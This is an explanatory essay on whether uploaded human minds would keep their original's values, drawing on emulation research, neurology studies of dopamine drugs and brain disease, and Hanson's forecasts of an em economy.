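# Would uploaded minds keep human values? How far uploads and other digital minds might drift from biological humans

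## What is an upload, and what would count as a large difference in values?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a human mind from a brain into a computer. A machine would scan a person's brain in very fine detail, and software would use the scan to reproduce how that brain works. If all went well, the software would think, remember and act much as the person did. Neuroscientists call the technique whole brain emulation. The software is called an upload, and the person whose brain was scanned is its original. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about what a society of uploads might look like, calls uploads "ems". Uploads are one kind of digital mind, a term that also covers minds engineers might build from scratch.

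Much of the writing about uploading is about whether the copy is really the same person and whether it feels anything. What uploads would care about is a separate question, and first intuitions about it conflict. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an upload as in a sense "aligned or mostly-aligned", meaning roughly that it would want what humans want. The same passage warns that an uploaded human would be very powerful, because it would think fast and could modify itself, and would also be "disconnected from humanity". Both descriptions could be right, perhaps of the same upload at different times.

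### How an upload would be made

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) laid out a plan for uploading that has changed little since. The first step is to scan the brain, which with present methods happens after death. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another).

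Researchers then have to turn the map into a model, in which each neuron becomes a small set of equations. In the simplest common version, the neuron adds up its incoming signals, leaks some of the charge away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A connectome supplies only some of the numbers these equations need. It lacks the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each cell, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Researchers can fit some of these numbers to recordings of living brains. Where no recordings exist, they have to infer the numbers from structure, which leaves a lot of room for error.

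Running the model means updating its state moment by moment, feeding it sights, sounds and bodily signals, and turning its output into speech or movement. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, includes an adequate body, real or virtual, among the requirements for emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that engineers could upload a brain without understanding it as a whole, as long as they had a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes. If they are right, engineers could copy a mother's love for her children without knowing where in the brain it sits, but they would also have no easy way to check that they had copied it.

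Emulation is a stricter standard than simulation. A brain in state *x(t)* at time *t*, with sensory input *I*, moves to its next state by one rule, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and produces behaviour by another, *O(t) = g(x(t))*. On Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, a second system simulates the brain if it produces the same behaviour from the same input, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if it also runs on the same *f*, so that its behaviour has the same internal causes.

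*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary to illustrate the gap between imitation and emulation. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The same applies to values. The model has the opinions the writer put on paper, but there is no particular reason to expect it to share whatever produced them.

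### How far the technology has come

No one has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when the map was first released. Computers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. One Chinese-led project simulated 86 billion, but its builders set the wiring from coarse imaging data, so the network doesn't copy any particular person's brain.

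Work on small animals is much further along. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of nearly the whole fruit fly brain, with over 127,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same simple equations and tuned only one number, a global scale for synaptic strength. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. The result is striking for such a crude model, and it is probably the best evidence so far that wiring alone accounts for much of what a brain does. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

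In March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, posted a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. A couple of days later, the startup's chief executive wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few of the model's output neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "walk". Separate controllers, which other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. A critical essay, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, points out that a few lines of script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video.

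In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe, Lawrence Hu and John Tuthill connected the wiring of a nematode worm to the virtual body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The resulting hybrid walked like a real fly. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy, at least when a trained network sits between the brain and the legs.

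The more important gap for values is that Eon Systems' fly model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal change, as the company acknowledges. A living fly responds to sugar differently depending on internal states such as being hungry, full or ready to mate. Those states are the nearest thing a fly has to wanting something, so animal emulation has produced almost no evidence yet on whether wants survive copying.

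How long this will last is uncertain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, reports that scientists estimate a full fly or zebrafish emulation is three to eight years away and a human one "a few decades" away. Eon hopes to go faster. It plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

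### What values are

Values are what a mind cares about for its own sake. Psychologists who measure values use a similar idea. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018), a paper on whom to upload first, borrows Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi's definition of values as "desirable, transsituational goals, varying in importance". The word "transsituational" matters here because a person keeps a value from one situation to the next, while most of what they do about it changes.

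Suppose a man works nights and thinks a lot about money because he wants to pay for his daughter's schooling. He wants the schooling so that she will have a good life, which he wants for its own sake. If schools became free, he would quit the night job and lose interest in money, but his values would be the same. If instead he kept piling up money after his daughter graduated, with nothing in mind to spend it on, his values would have changed, because he would now want money for its own sake.

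With uploads, it would often be easy to mistake a change in means for a change in values. An upload needs no food or bedroom, but it does need electricity and computer time. If it stops caring about the price of bread and starts following the price of processors, only what it needs to buy has changed. Habits, skills and beliefs can also change while values stay the same. Two parents who disagree about whether a medicine is safe may both want a healthy child. The practical test is to find a case where the means no longer serves the end, and see which one the mind pursues. This is hard even with people, but anyone who judges uploads only by their daily conduct will overcount the differences in values.

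Value drift is a change in values over time, in one mind or across a population, that nobody intended. If an upload asks for an edit to make it more patient, the added patience may be a change in values, but it isn't drift, because the upload chose it. If the same edit unintentionally weakens the upload's affection for its friends, that change is drift.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

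Asking whether uploads would "keep human values" could mean asking whether an upload, on its first day, cares about the same things as its original. Feygin and colleagues explicitly assume that it would share the original's "internal value system". Brains are noisy and very probably chaotic (as few as three connected neurons can be), so tiny disturbances grow, and even a perfect copy would not do exactly what its original does. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an upload stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise, which is the fair standard for the first day.

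The question could also be about that same upload after it has run for a very long time, say a thousand years of experience. We could compare it with its original on the day of the scan, or with the person the original would have become after living as long. People change between twenty and seventy anyway, so the first baseline attributes to uploading some change that would have happened without it. The second is fairer, but nobody has ever lived a thousand years, so we have nobody to compare the upload with.

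The last possibility is to compare all uploads with all humans. This comparison can give quite a different result from the other two, because a population's values can change while every mind in it stays the same. Suppose a hundred people upload, fifty who live for their work and fifty who live for their leisure. The workers each make nine extra copies of themselves and the others make none. Leisure-lovers fall from 50% of the population to 9%, though no upload's values have changed. The starting mix matters too. Feygin and colleagues would pick their first upload for benevolence and a concern for everyone's welfare, and would take nobody under 21 or over 65. Uploads chosen that way would differ from humanity at large even before they were run.

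Five things could open a gap in one or more of these comparisons:

- **Copying error:** the scan or the model misses something in the brain on which the original's values depended.
- **New circumstances:** an intact copy lives without a biological body, perhaps at a different speed and among duplicates of itself, and those experiences change what it cares about.
- **Loss of sexual reproduction:** the shuffling of two parents' genes in every generation may be part of what holds human minds to a common design, and uploads would multiply without it.
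- **Selection:** some uploads get copied more often than others, and whatever they care about spreads with them.
- **Editing:** somebody, possibly the upload itself, changes the software on purpose.

Only copying error can matter on the first day. Selection, and any effect of losing sex, can show up only in a population.

### How large is large?

Feygin and colleagues also report that Schwartz's research sorts human values, across cultures and religions, into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close by), tradition, conformity and security. The list can help us roughly measure how much two minds differ in values, because they can weigh the ten types differently or one can lack a type that the other has.

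Siblings differ in how much weight they give to shared values. One sister takes the safe job near her parents and the other emigrates, but both value security and adventure, and each can see what the other is after. Cultures also differ in these weights, on average, and in what their members think a value such as tradition demands. Two siblings may well be further apart than the averages of two neighbouring countries, because an average hides the spread of people within it. Two historical eras can be further apart still (crowds once watched public executions as entertainment), though some of that difference surely lies in beliefs and circumstances rather than in ultimate goals.

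The list of values itself differs between species. An octopus lives mostly alone and never meets its grown young, so it presumably has nothing like tradition, or benevolence as a human parent would know it. Two arbitrary possible minds might have no values in common. One might care only about finding prime numbers and the other only about keeping a certain rock dry. Evolution would be unlikely to produce either, but both are logically possible, and this end of the scale has no upper limit.

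Counting the types of value that change is only one way to measure the difference, and it can mislead. Suppose an upload is human in every respect except that the suffering of others no longer moves it. By the count, it has lost one or two types in ten and remains far closer to its original than any octopus is, but its neighbours would call the difference enormous. Another upload might keep every human concern and add a dozen passions for patterns in data that no human could perceive. That is a large change by the count, yet people might still enjoy its company.

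The answer therefore depends on which minds are compared and how the difference is measured. An upload could be closer to its original on the first day than any sibling ever was, and its descendants could still end up as far from humanity as another species is.

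## Would an upload start with its original's values?

An upload would start with the same values as its original unless errors in the copying changed them.

### The argument from a perfect copy

A woman who values honesty tells the truth even when a lie would benefit her, feels bad on the rare occasions when she lies, and thinks less of people who lie to her. She would respond the same way in situations she will never encounter. Her valuing honesty consists largely, perhaps entirely, of these dispositions, which are facts about what she would do or feel in response to some input. A perfect emulation responds to every input as her brain would, so it has her dispositions, and with them her values.

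The claim about responses is easy to prove. Take Sandberg and Bostrom's notation again, with a brain state *x*, an update rule *f* and an output function *g*. Let the software have states *X*, a rule *F* and an output function *G*, and let ψ be a one-to-one translation of brain states into software states. The copy is perfect if it starts in the translated state, *X(0) = ψ(x(0))*, and if the translation respects both the rule, *F(I, ψ(x)) = ψ(f(I, x))*, and the output, *G(ψ(x)) = g(x)*. Now suppose brain and software match at time *t*, so that *X(t) = ψ(x(t))*. Then *X(t+1) = F(I, ψ(x(t))) = ψ(f(I, x(t))) = ψ(x(t+1))*. They still match one step later, and so at every later step, and their outputs are identical throughout. The proof holds for any series of inputs, including temptations that never actually arise. (Random noise in the brain can count as one more input.)

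The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls such a copy a functional isomorph. In it, a computational element reproduces the input and output of every neuron, and of the brain's other components "to the extent that these are relevant". To argue that uploads could be conscious, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain piece by piece, with parts that interact with their neighbours exactly as the old ones did. The person would behave the same at every stage and notice nothing, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that their experience could fade. The thought experiment is even more persuasive about values. If the honest woman still tells the truth and regrets her lies after each replacement, it is hard to say when she could have stopped valuing honesty.

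Even an upload that felt nothing would protect the same people and make the same sacrifices as its original, so for most practical purposes its values would be the same. Its love might still differ from the original's if love is partly a feeling and software can act lovingly without feeling anything. Ruling out an unfeeling upload would require Chalmers's further conclusion that experience depends only on how a system is organised, which biological theories of consciousness deny.

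The argument seems sound to me as far as it goes, but it packs the whole difficulty into the word "perfect".

The software must follow the right rule, begin in the right state, and receive the right inputs from a body and a world. Brain activity must also be something a computer can calculate, which Chalmers assumes. No real upload will meet these conditions exactly, so it matters in practice which values small departures from them would damage.

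### What each level of detail leaves out

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which engineers might emulate a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Their plan relies on "scale separation", the hope that details below some level make no difference. Computers have such a level, so software that emulates an old games console can track the bits and ignore the voltages, but nobody knows yet whether brains have one.

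The table lists the levels that matter most for values. Its first two columns follow the roadmap, and the third is inferred from what each model omits.

| Level | What the model tracks | What a copy might lose if the model stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Region connectivity | Which brain regions connect to which | Nearly everything individual, since this map is much the same in all humans |
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | Particular attachments, such as love for one child rather than children in general |
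| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the state of each synapse | The action of dopamine and other chemicals that retune whole circuits |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages, and how chemicals are currently shifting them | The spread of those chemicals between cells |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | Slow effects that work through genes, including many effects of sex and stress hormones |
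| 7. Proteome | Proteins and gene activity | Probably little, unless the exact arrangement of molecules matters |

The step from level 4 to level 5 looks like the most important one for values. In a plain spiking network, a dopamine neuron pushes its targets towards or away from firing, like any other neuron. Real dopamine also changes how its targets respond to everything else, and it spreads well beyond the synapse. Simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite put detectable dopamine up to 20 micrometres from a single release. Dopamine does much to make things seem worth pursuing, so a level 4 copy of a father might recognise his daughter and remember her birthday, yet feel too little or too much pull towards her.

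Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap thought emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Sandberg and Bostrom think modelling all the modulating chemicals is "probably crucial", because they affect mood and learning. In 2008 neuroscientists knew of more than 200 such chemicals and were finding more every year.

Cost gives companies a reason to emulate the brain in less detail. The roadmap estimates that running a human brain in real time takes about 10¹⁸ calculations a second at level 4, 10²² at level 5 and 10²⁵ at level 6. A company that stopped at level 4, which models spiking neurons, would cut its computing bill ten-thousandfold compared with level 5, but much of what makes things matter to a person depends on details just beyond level 4. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect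 firms to sell emulations in tiers, with poorer customers getting the cruder ones.

### What a scan can and cannot recover

A model that includes dopamine still needs the right numbers for it, and a map of the wiring lacks many of them. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose imaging the molecules as well. A count of receptors does not give the strength of a connection, so the team would also measure how the same tissue responds to stimulation and drugs, and train software to predict those responses from the images. The paired data needed for this do not yet exist.

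A scan of dead tissue also can't show which chemicals were circulating in the brain at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an upload to lose its memory of the period just before the scan as a result, and they point out that people have recovered from near-drowning in icy water after their brain activity stopped for a while. Those people came back as themselves, so whatever carries their values must survive in the brain's structure. For an upload, losing the person's mood at the time of the scan matters much less than misreading the settings that produce their usual moods.

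The remaining errors would matter less if they were random than if they were shared. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 similar inputs, and the software's estimate of each is off by about 10%, at random too high or too low. The errors mostly cancel, and the relative error in the total is about 10% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.1%. If the software instead underestimates every input by 10%, the total is also 10% too low. A few million misread synapses scattered around the brain might therefore do less harm than one wrong assumption about how a type of dopamine receptor works.

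Some evidence suggests that brains tolerate scattered damage. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still preferred the same line orientations. Kording and colleagues note that artificial neural networks also still work when their numbers are rounded, but add that nobody knows how errors would compound across a whole emulated brain.

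In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows for copies that fall well short of the original. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, such a copy might resemble humans in general rather than a particular person, or might do some human tasks while being alien in other respects. The second outcome seems quite likely if engineers tune their models to do well on whatever is easiest to measure. They would notice and fix an emulation that couldn't speak, but they could mistake one that spoke well and had lost interest in its children for a success.

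### Noise and analogue computation

Corry Shores doubts that better engineering would close the gap. His *Misbehaving Machines* (2011) argues that brains use quantities that vary continuously, such as the interval between two pulses, whereas digital computers must round them. In one of his examples, the digital copy of an audiophile might not share the original's love of analogue sound. He also cites an experiment by A. F. Murray in which noise of around 20% in an artificial network improved its learning, while digital rounding made learning worse.

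Sandberg and Bostrom had already pointed out that each extra bit of precision halves the rounding error, so the error eventually becomes smaller than the brain's own noise, and the brain could not have used any finer precision. Murray's result shows that noise can be useful, but engineers can add noise to a digital model. The audiophile's taste should then survive along with everything else, since it depends on how the brain responds to signals it can distinguish.

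Shores also argues that the brain's noise is "wild", with rare, very large swings that are not independent of one another, so a copy might diverge and become somebody else. One writer, replying on the forum LessWrong, accepts that copies diverge but denies that noise contributes much. The writer imagines a man who resolves to become a Muslim if a particular bit in his memory is a 1 and an atheist if it is a 0. If the upload's only error is in that bit, one of the two becomes a Muslim and the other an atheist.

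The example is contrived, but it shows that the size of an error need not match the size of its effect. Still, most people's values do not depend on a single bit. Living brains are always noisy, yet people's values stay roughly the same from one day to the next. An upload with the same kind of noise should have values that are about as stable.

### How sensitive are values to small changes in the brain?

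Some neurology patients provide a rough test, because one thing in their brains is altered while most of the wiring stays the same. The best evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which kills neurons that make dopamine. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. A patient who starts taking one resembles an upload whose wiring was copied correctly but whose dopamine signaling was set wrong.

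Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a large study of the side effects in 2010, with support from a manufacturer. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they randomly selected 3,090 patients during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about gambling, sex, shopping and binge eating. When the team first presented the figures, MDedge reported that 17% of the patients on dopamine agonists had at least one impulse control disorder, against 7% of the other patients. In the same two groups, compulsive buying affected 7.2% against 2.9%, binge eating 5.6% against 1.7%, compulsive sexual behaviour 4.4% against 1.7%, and pathological gambling 3.5% against 1.6%.

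A survey taken at one moment cannot prove that the drug caused the disorders, but other studies also suggest that it did. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, found that the disorders became more common over time, affecting almost half of the patients after five years, and that both dose and length of treatment were associated with them. Patients who stopped taking the drug no longer had significantly higher odds of a disorder than people who had never taken it, but those who only reduced their dose still had a raised rate. The disease itself seems a less likely cause. In one study in the review *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson’s disease patients*, 18 of 103 untreated patients screened positive for a disorder, a rate similar to that of healthy people, and none met the full criteria.

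It is harder to say whether these patients' *values* changed. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* defines the disorders as a "failure to resist an impulse" that does harm. A man who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it still values his family's security, but the drug has given him a craving that overpowers that value. Another man might come to see gambling as the purpose of his life. The interviews did not distinguish between these two kinds of gambler.

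Changing one chemical setting can alter what a person pursues, sometimes ruinously, even when the brain's wiring stays nearly the same. Yet 83% of the patients on the drugs had none of the four disorders when Weintraub's team interviewed them. The effect also seems to fade when the drug stops, which suggests that an upload with a wrong setting might recover once somebody corrected it. The comparison with uploads is loose, though, because these patients' brains were already diseased and a poor emulation could get dozens of chemicals wrong at once.

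Deep brain stimulation is a less clear case. Surgeons implant electrodes, often in a small region called the subthalamic nucleus, and pulses of current ease the symptoms of Parkinson's. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported on 29 patients, many of whom moved better but said they no longer felt like themselves. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2018 and argued that very few first-hand studies supported the widespread claim that stimulation changes personality. Doctors usually reduce dopamine drugs after the operation, which can itself leave patients apathetic, and a person who suddenly regains the use of their body may rethink a marriage or a job for good reasons. If years of artificial current deep in the brain produce changes this hard to identify, an upload's values may survive small errors, but the evidence is too unclear to rely on.

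In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied cruder damage by questioning relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often destroys sympathy and restraint early; Alzheimer's disease, which usually affects memory first; and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly attacks the nerves that control movement. Relatives saw the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in ALS. Changes in moral character accounted for most of the change they saw, and memory loss had no measurable influence of its own.

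The study measured relatives' perceptions, and these diseases kill far more tissue than a decent scan would miss, so it is weak evidence of how likely an upload is to lose its values. But it shows that moral character can deteriorate while much of memory remains, and that families may mind the moral change more than forgetfulness.

### Does love need a body?

Some critics think that even a flawless copy of the brain would fail to keep its original's values, because love and care belong to the whole living body. They point out that the same brain on a steady drip of cocaine would soon care about different things. Defenders of uploading reply that cocaine works by changing the brain, as one would expect if values depend on the brain. They also point to people who have been quadriplegic all their lives and love their families as much as anyone does. If an emulation replaced such a person's brain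 and received the same signals through the same nerves, it is hard to see why that person would stop loving their family.

An upload would have no reason to stop loving anybody on its first day, even if it no longer needed looking after in the way a human does. A father, for example, does not love his daughter in order to be fed. A fragile creature does have good reason to love the people who look after it, which may explain why humans evolved to love, and losing that need may matter over years of life as software.

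A better answer is that quadriplegics' glands still release hormones into the blood, and the vagus nerve still connects their brainstem to their heart and gut because it doesn't pass through the spinal cord. Their lives show that people can love without movement and most of their sense of touch, but they can't show whether love would survive without a heartbeat or hormones.

Studies of spinal injury give limited evidence about how much emotions depend on feedback from the body. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, himself paraplegic, interviewed 25 men with injured spinal cords. They reported weaker anger and fear than before, especially the men with injuries high in the neck, but also said they were more tearful and sentimental. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with such injuries still had intense emotions, some of them stronger than before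 the injury. Both studies relied on people's memories of how they used to feel. Even Hohmann's results, the more worrying of the two, suggest only that bodily feedback adjusts the strength of some emotions, not that it determines whom a person loves.

An upload could be given a simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body supplies the brain with perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change slowly, and they expect this chemistry to be fairly simple to model compared with the brain. The spinal cord has about one neuron for every 10,000 in the brain, so scanning it too would add almost no work. The greater risk is that engineers would give everybody the same standard body. An upload might then wake with different testosterone or cortisol levels from its original's, and unlike scattered errors in synapses, a wrong hormone level would push the whole brain in one direction.

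### How anyone could check

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the real person. They propose to measure it with large batteries of tests, some of the network's activity and others of the person's abilities, such as noticing when a letter in a sequence matches the one a few places back. The upload should match the original's scores, so an upload of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. The proposed batteries include some tests of social behaviour, but Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. They also expect needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading, and suggest running the first tests immediately to distinguish copying errors from later changes.

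Other standards in the field focus mainly on memory and skill. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for emulating an individual is that the copy keeps most of the person's memories and skills and resembles the original brain more than any other brain. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 people who work on preserving brains, and 81% of those who answered said intact wiring would convince them that the information behind identity and most long-term memories had survived, though the question did not mention values.

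An upload could pass all these tests and still have lost something its family would immediately miss. It might also pass a questionnaire about values, because it would remember what its original used to say. Something similar happened to a patient known as EVR, who lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. He kept his high intelligence and did well on tests of moral reasoning, but his marriages and finances collapsed.

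Better tests would look at choices that require giving something up. Before the scan, researchers could have the original divide real money between herself and a charity on twenty different days. If she gave away between 10% and 30%, an upload that gave 22% would be within her normal range, and one that gave nothing every time would deserve a closer look. Her husband could talk to the upload for a week and say whether she still seemed to care about him. Researchers could also publish their predictions in advance for conditions they had not used to tune the model, as Kording and colleagues advise for models of brain tissue.

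Some values affect behavior only in rare situations. Few people ever learn whether they would risk their lives to hide a refugee, so there would be no record of the original's choice to compare with the upload's. Passing easier tests would not settle the question, because many different settings of a neural model can produce the same recorded activity but different activity in new conditions. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building one emulation at the highest possible resolution and using it as a standard for less detailed ones. Researchers could place both emulations in a convincing virtual world, have a refugee ask each for shelter, and compare their responses. This would show what the less detailed emulation had lost relative to the more detailed one, but neither could be checked against the original, whose brain would already have been sliced up.

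## How would life as software change an upload over time?

Even if an upload starts out with all its original's values and nobody edits it afterwards, it would live in circumstances no human has known. Its body would not age, and it could run much faster or slower than a brain. A thousand other copies of it might exist, some for only an afternoon. Circumstances change people's values to some extent, and they could change an upload's too.

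### Hanson's forecast

Hanson (2016) gives the most detailed picture of such a life in *The Age of Em*. He assumes that uploads, or "ems", are cheap to copy but hard to redesign, and that governments do little to regulate them. Employers could then copy one excellent worker a thousand times instead of hiring a thousand good ones. Competition from the copies would push almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Most ems would work most of the time, typically at about 1,000 times human speed. Much of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that start in the morning and end or retire by the evening, often after a single task lasting about an hour.

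Hanson's ems are poor but comfortable. Simulated luxuries cost very little, and ems need not feel hunger, exhaustion or pain.

He doesn't claim much certainty about this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his estimate that the analysis should usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold. Without assuming that they hold, his estimate is 10%.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* lists many of the book's implications for ems' values and adds some arguments of his own. Some items concern selection, such as employers' preference for copying willing workers. Others concern how living as an em would change a mind, and those are the ones relevant to a single faithful upload.

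### How new circumstances might act on old values

Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The dual route to value change*, identify five things that can help a person's values change: priming (cues that bring a value to mind), adaptation to new conditions, identification with a group, the wish to be consistent, and direct persuasion. Most of the arguments about ems rely on adaptation, identification or consistency.

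Oesterheld expects ems to care about animals more than humans do. Someone who eats meat but hates cruelty holds two conflicting attitudes. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance, and people often relieve it by changing what they think instead of what they do. A meat-eater might decide that pigs don't suffer much, for example. Ems would have less need of such excuses because they would have no reason to farm animals or test drugs on them. But they still might not come to care about animals, because they might never think about them.

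Hanson expects poverty to push ems back towards what he calls farmer values, such as hard work, self-control, religion, honour and respect for rank. In his account, strong cultural pressure turned foragers into farmers. Industrial wealth has since relaxed that pressure, and people have drifted back towards foragers' tastes for sharing, leisure, travel and variety. Ems living near subsistence would feel the pressure again, although Hanson thinks their attitudes to sex would stay closer to foragers'.

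These two predictions conflict. In a passage Oesterheld quotes, Hanson describes farmer-like ems as less bothered by violence towards the traditional victims of domination, including animals. Poverty might therefore undo any concern for animals that the end of farming had created.

Oesterheld suggests that uploads might care less about the suffering of others because they would suffer so little themselves. But a faithful upload would remember its original's toothaches and bereavements, so any loss of concern would probably come only after those memories had faded.

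Copying might change what ems identify with. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families. An em would think of a spur's ending as choosing not to remember part of itself, rather than as a death. Oesterheld adds that ems might come to see the clan rather than the individual as what matters morally, much as many people care more about saving a species than each animal in it.

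Some of this would be a change in beliefs rather than values. An uploaded woman who believes she lives on in her other copies can let one of them end and still want to survive as much as anyone does. Asking the last remaining copy to end itself would better test whether she had lost the wish to live. Oesterheld thinks ems would probably still want at least one copy to survive, which suggests that they would keep the wish to live but no longer apply it to each copy.

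Most ems would not have children, and Oesterheld thinks this could make them more compassionate towards others. He cites 2014 research by Michael Gilead and Nira Liberman, who found that thinking about caregiving made people more biased against outsiders who seemed threatening. But parenthood can also widen people's concerns. University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents’ environmental concerns?* summarises a German study in which graduates with children of primary-school age worried more about the environment and climate than they had before becoming parents. Uploaded parents would still have the children they had before uploading, so only people who uploaded before having children would miss parenthood entirely.

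Oesterheld warns that arguments like these should shift probabilities by "single percentage points at most". He says this partly because he was also applying them to civilisations on other planets, but he considers predictions about ems on Earth very difficult too. By that standard, someone who started at a 50% chance that uploads would care more about animals than humans do might move to 53%, but not to 80%. The conflicting arguments about animals support his caution, because each sounds plausible by itself and nobody knows how to weigh one against another.

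### What happens to people whose lives change

No human has lived as software, but psychologists have tracked the values of people as they changed jobs, emigrated or had children.

In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) measured the values of 135 Australian adults twice, two years apart. They also asked which of 33 major life events had happened to each person in between, from a change of school to the death of a spouse, and scored every event by how much it tends to disrupt a life. People with higher scores changed their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so the scores accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed.

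The events also did not push everyone in the same direction. Tradition was the only specific value that changed significantly more in people who had been through greater upheaval, and it did not consistently rise or fall. This is a problem for forecasts like Hanson's, which predict both that uploads would change and in which direction.

Across four studies, the same team found that when people came to care more about one value, they tended to care less about the values that conflict with it. If uploads followed the same pattern, an upload that came to prize obedience would probably prize independence less. Its values could change a lot and still relate to one another as a human's do.

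Uploading would change almost every part of life at once, so emigration is a closer comparison than a new job. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) compared several such changes. During training, police recruits did not move towards the values that suit police work, and psychology and business students did not, on the whole, move towards the values of their future professions. Bardi and colleagues suggest that people whose working day changes can still pursue their old values in the evenings.

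The values of Polish migrants to Britain did move closer to those of British people. The team recruited 418 migrants within three months of their arrival and analysed the 151 who stayed in Britain and answered all three surveys over the next eighteen months. The overall difference between their values and those of British people of similar age had an effect size of 0.31 in the first survey, 0.26 nine months later and 0.16 at the end.

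About half the gap between the Polish migrants' values and British ones closed in a year and a half, which is fast for something as stable as values. But only two of the ten values changed significantly when taken individually, and one of them, self-direction (independence in thought and action), began close to the British level and ended above it. Even on arrival, the migrants' values were closer to British ones than other Poles' were, perhaps because people with such values are more willing to move to Britain. People who choose to upload may likewise be better suited than most to life as software.

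Unlike the Polish migrants, who moved towards the values of an existing society, the first uploads would have no established society of uploads to join. They might have little to follow except one another's example.

Some changes of this kind do not last. *The New State That We Are Building* mentions another long-term study of migrants, whose values had returned to their earlier levels by a two-year follow-up. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (2025) recounts that Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only briefly. Polish adults also cared more about security two weeks into their first COVID-19 lockdown, but according to *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, the increase was already fading two weeks later. The Finnish result is not very surprising, because ordinary life in Finland went on. The migrants'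 result is more interesting because their values returned to earlier levels while most of them were presumably still living in the new country.

These studies also raise a doubt about Hanson's poverty argument. War and terrorism seem to make people care more about security and tradition, but both put people in danger, whereas Hanson's ems are poor without being hungry or ill. Low wages alone might not have the same effect.

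Hanson's other evidence is that people in poor countries today hold different values from people in rich ones. He cites the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who think people acquire such values mainly in their formative years. If they are right, the upload of a fifty-year-old surgeon from a rich country would keep the outlook she grew up with, even if she was poor as an upload. Poverty would mainly shape uploads of people scanned young. Hanson expects people at the peak of their careers to be scanned first, and younger people later.

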